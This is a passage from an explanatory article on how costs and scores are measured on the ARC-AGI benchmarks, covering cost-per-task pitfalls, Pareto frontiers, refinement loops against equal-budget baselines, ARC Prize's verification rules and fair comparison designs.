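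An API price includes the provider's profit and may help pay for training the model, while rent covers only the use of hardware. A Kaggle team that downloads a Qwen model pays nothing for its training, because Alibaba has already paid. ARC Prize uses retail prices for commercial models because it wants figures that anyone can check. But a price change then alters a system's cost even if the system does the same work, as happened with the o3 preview.

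Training before the test is a one-time cost, so its share per task depends on how many tasks the system will do. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports times for both this initial training and test-time training in VARC, a network with 18 million parameters that treats grids as images. In one version, the initial training took 281 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors, and test-time training took about 29 minutes per task. If an A100 costs $2 an hour, that is about $560 once and 95 cents per task. The initial training adds $1.40 per task when spread over the 400 test tasks, but would add less than a cent over 100,000 tasks.

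Cost per task also leaves out everything a team tried before its final run. The experiments in that study took about 4,900 processor-hours, not counting failed jobs and development. Nguyen and Trinh's 189 Kaggle runs would have cost around $9,500 at $50 each, but their best system's cost per task includes only one of them. Hardly anyone reports the cost of developers' time.

The cost of running a single system can vary a lot. Land's solver cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private set, about twice as much as on the public set. He thinks most of the difference came from failed API calls, which his program had to repeat. On the public set, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded. On ARC-AGI-1, the same solver cost $11.40 per task because its first candidates agreed more often, which let it stop early.

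The number of tasks can be ambiguous too. An earlier version of ARC Prize's leaderboard page described Kaggle systems as having $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task. The usual figure of 20 cents is based on 240 tasks and is probably right, because a Kaggle run covers both hidden sets.

### Reading a plot of score against cost

ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task. One system dominates another if it is cheaper and scores higher. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best score available at each price. The table lists semi-private ARC-AGI-2 results in order of cost. Most come from Land's copy of the leaderboard on February 3, 2026.

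| System | Cost per task | Score | Cheapest system that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | $0.20 | 27.6% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.23 | 33.6% | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.81 | 31% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| GPT-5.2, high | $1.39 | 43.3% | none |
| GPT-5.2, X-High | $1.90 | 52.9% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.40 | 37.6% | GPT-5.2, high |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, medium | $8.99 | 38.5% | GPT-5.2, high |
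| GPT-5.2 Pro, high | $15.72 | 54.2% | none |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | $30.57 | 54.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro, high |
| Land | $38.99 | 72.9% | none |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | $77.16 | 45.1% | GPT-5.2, X-High |

The most expensive system is far from the frontier. This is common, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which found the most expensive model on the frontier in only one of nine other benchmarks.

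Small differences can decide whether a system is on the frontier. GPT-5.2 Pro dominates Poetiq's system only because of a 0.2-point lead. If NVARC's cost were 42 cents instead of 20, Gemini 3 Flash would dominate it.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter frontier that also allows mixtures of systems. For example, sending a random 77% of the tasks to Land's solver and the rest to GPT-5.2 X-High would cost $30.57 on average, the same as Poetiq's system, and the expected score would be 68%. A similar mixture at $15.72, the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro, would score about 60%. Neither Poetiq's system nor GPT-5.2 Pro is therefore on the stricter frontier.

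The plots usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from $0.81 to $30.57 looks the same as a step from 1 cent to 38 cents, although the first adds almost $30 per task. The frontier moves quickly. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was released six months later and costs 4 cents per task, dominates every system in the table except Land's.

### What Poetiq's 23 points cost

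Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the total cost of running 120 tasks about 38-fold, from about $97 to $3,670. The model alone cost $2.60 per solved task, while each additional task the loop solved cost about $130.

Poetiq's system was soon a bad deal for buyers, because GPT-5.2 X-High scored almost as high for $1.90 per task. Switching to it from Gemini 3 Pro gained about 22 points for an extra $1.09. For a researcher, whether the loop was a good idea depends instead on what Gemini 3 Pro would have scored if Poetiq had spent the same money on repeated calls and a vote.

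Nobody seems to have published this test. It would take about 38 repeats of the model's own run, which at the same prices would cost no more than Poetiq's run did. A plain vote would be a slightly unfair baseline, because Poetiq's system can check programs on the demonstrations. A fairer baseline would have the model write many new programs, discard those that fail the demonstrations, and take a vote among the rest.

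Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, came fairly close to such a test. They had Gemini 3 Pro write eight programs per task in Prolog, a logic programming language, and chose two by a vote that also considered how well they fitted the demonstrations. They then allowed up to nine revisions of each program:

| Version | Score on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks |
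|---|---|
| Eight programs, no revision | 31.11% |
| Revision after seeing the wrong outputs and errors | 43.33% |
| The same, with a trace of how the program reached each output | 53.33% |

The first two versions had very different budgets, since revision allows up to 80 programs instead of eight. A fair baseline would have generated 80 new programs without revision. The last two versions had the same limit on revisions, so the ten-point gain from the traces is better evidence, although the traces also made the prompts longer. Repeated runs of the full system had a standard deviation of about one point, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain.

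The earlier comparisons by Berman and Trelis matched the number of attempts. Neither found a clear benefit from revision, but both used much weaker models than Gemini 3 Pro.

Moghe and Chin compared their two harnesses at similar cost, and the one that could request new pattern descriptions did as well or better. They didn't give their single-call baseline the same budget. A call with written reasoning cost $0.004, so the $0.62 their best system cost per task would have paid for about 155 calls. However, their other results suggest that repeating the same step soon stops helping. Their first harness never scored above 45.5% with only one agent describing patterns, even with five programs per task, but it reached 57.5% with five such agents.

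More careful equal-budget tests exist outside ARC. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested seven methods on maths problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He counted every token each method generated, then compared its accuracy with that of a vote over separate answers generated with the same number of tokens. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model judged or rewrote its own answers.

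*CoRefine* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to revise and when to stop. On most of its benchmarks, the method matched or beat a vote over 20 answers while using a twelfth to a half of the tokens. On one set of competition maths problems, it scored 11.7 points higher with almost the same number of tokens.

Mirzaei's result probably doesn't apply to Poetiq's loop, because his models had no outside check on their answers. On ARC, a failure on a demonstration gives the model new information. Repeated calls alone would probably still have produced part of Poetiq's 23-point gain. Most of Land's gain came from producing many candidates, though those candidates came from several models and forms of prompt. The 23 points are therefore best read as the combined gain from revision and many more attempts.

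### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize announced the ARC Prize Verified programme in November 2025 because self-reported scores came from tests with different tasks, prompts and other details. Only scores from ARC Prize's own tests on hidden tasks count as verified. An academic panel reviews the testing policy, but not each result. Several AI companies whose models ARC Prize tests also donate to it. According to ARC Prize, these donors have no influence over the tests and no special access to hidden tasks.

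| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified scores use hidden tasks | Developers can't simply store the answers | Practice on similar public tasks |
| No added harness for models on the grid tests | All models take the same test | What the provider does behind its API |
| At most $10,000 per run | Nobody can buy a score with unlimited attempts | Large differences in spending below the limit |
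| Retail prices | Outsiders can check the cost | How much computation the model used |
| One run, no averaging | Nobody can report the best of several runs | Luck in that run |
| Open code that runs in under 12 hours, for outside systems | Others can repeat the result | How much preparation went into it |

The $10,000 limit doesn't equalise budgets, because a system can spend far less. In the February table, Gemini 3 Flash's run cost about $28 and Deep Think's about $9,300. There is no limit on the computing power or money used for pretraining.

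The leaderboard also sorts systems into four classes: base models, reasoning systems, refinement systems and Kaggle systems. Readers can tell from the class whether a score comes from a purpose-built system, but budgets can still differ, even within a class. ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong and marks results from incomplete tests as previews. For ARC-AGI-3, it labels each score with the harness used.

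ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and to qualify, a commercial API must earn its provider more than $10 million a month. The idea is that a company with many paying customers has to make its model useful for more than one benchmark. Smaller developers can submit to the community leaderboard, from which ARC Prize selects a few exceptional open-source systems to verify.

ARC Prize accepts the verified score of such a system only if it is close to the public score. On ARC-AGI-2, the two must be within three points. This limit is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. If both sets are equally hard and a system solves half of all such tasks, its two scores will differ by more than three points about 60% of the time by chance alone. Land's two scores, 3.2 points apart, would narrowly fail. On ARC-AGI-3, the limit is 15 points, and ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be the higher one,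 although GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games.

ARC Prize gives entries on the community leaderboard only a light review, and developers reported most of the scores themselves. The leaderboard does confirm that two older ARC-AGI-2 results, Berman's 29.4% and Pang's 26.0%, are semi-private scores. It lists total costs of $3,648 for Berman ($30.40 per task) and $476 for Pang ($3.97 per task), so Berman's system solved four more tasks at almost eight times the cost.

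Other costs on the list are harder to trust. A refinement system by Noemon, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, is listed at $4. This must be the cost per task, since Imbue's system cost $8.71 per task with the same model. Greenblatt's 2024 run is listed at $40,000, which matches the doubtful estimate of $400 per task if that total covers only the 100 hidden tasks.

The list also has no column for the base model. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a system called DreamTeam scored 38.1% for $18,000 in May 2026, and one called baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400 in July. Readers can't tell from the list how much of that improvement came from a newer model.

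### Four questions and how to test them

A fair comparison keeps one thing the same, and which one depends on the question:

| Question | What to keep the same |
|---|---|
| Which model is stronger? | The harness |
| What does a harness add? | The model |
| Which system is the better buy? | The budget |
| Which method learns new tasks most efficiently? | The prior data |

To compare models, a tester should also match their reasoning settings. With Qiu and colleagues' full system, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored 98.33%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.67% and GPT-5.2 at its low setting 30.00%. The last score is a poor measure of GPT-5.2 at its best, since the same model scored 52.9% at X-High without a harness. Using more than one harness is also safer, because the order of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 changed with the harness.

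To measure how much a harness helps, a tester runs the same model with and without it, and gives the model alone enough extra attempts to cost the same. The result still applies only to that model. Qiu and colleagues' method, for example, was useful only when it started from programs that were nearly right. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 3.75% to 5.00% when Claude wrote the first programs, and from 27.92% to 42.92% when Claude repaired programs written by Gemini 3 Pro.

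A buyer should compare total costs for the number of tasks they expect to run. In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues on questions that require searching Wikipedia, spending more on choosing the prompts in advance cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53% with similar accuracy. The savings covered the extra spending after 1,350 tasks. The researchers recommend comparing costs in dollars for buying decisions, but using measures such as computation for scientific comparisons, because prices change and large providers can charge less.

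Learning efficiency is the hardest thing to compare, because the tester has to control what each system learned beforehand. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck did this for VARC and the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1. The published scores were 54.5% and 44.6%, but VARC had trained on hundreds of thousands of extra examples, and the Tiny Recursive Model had trained on the demonstrations of all the test tasks together. When both systems used the same training tasks, did separate test-time training for each test task and had the same choice of budgets, their best scores were 40.0% and 37.5%.

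The ranking also depended on the budget. VARC scored higher in 14 of 20 matched settings and the Tiny Recursive Model in the other six. Without any earlier training, VARC reached 35.5% and the Tiny Recursive Model 19.6%. Each result comes from a single run, and VARC has more than twice as many parameters, so the experiment doesn't show which design is better. But most of the ten-point gap between the published scores disappears when the data and budgets match. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, because it would require retraining both models on the same data.
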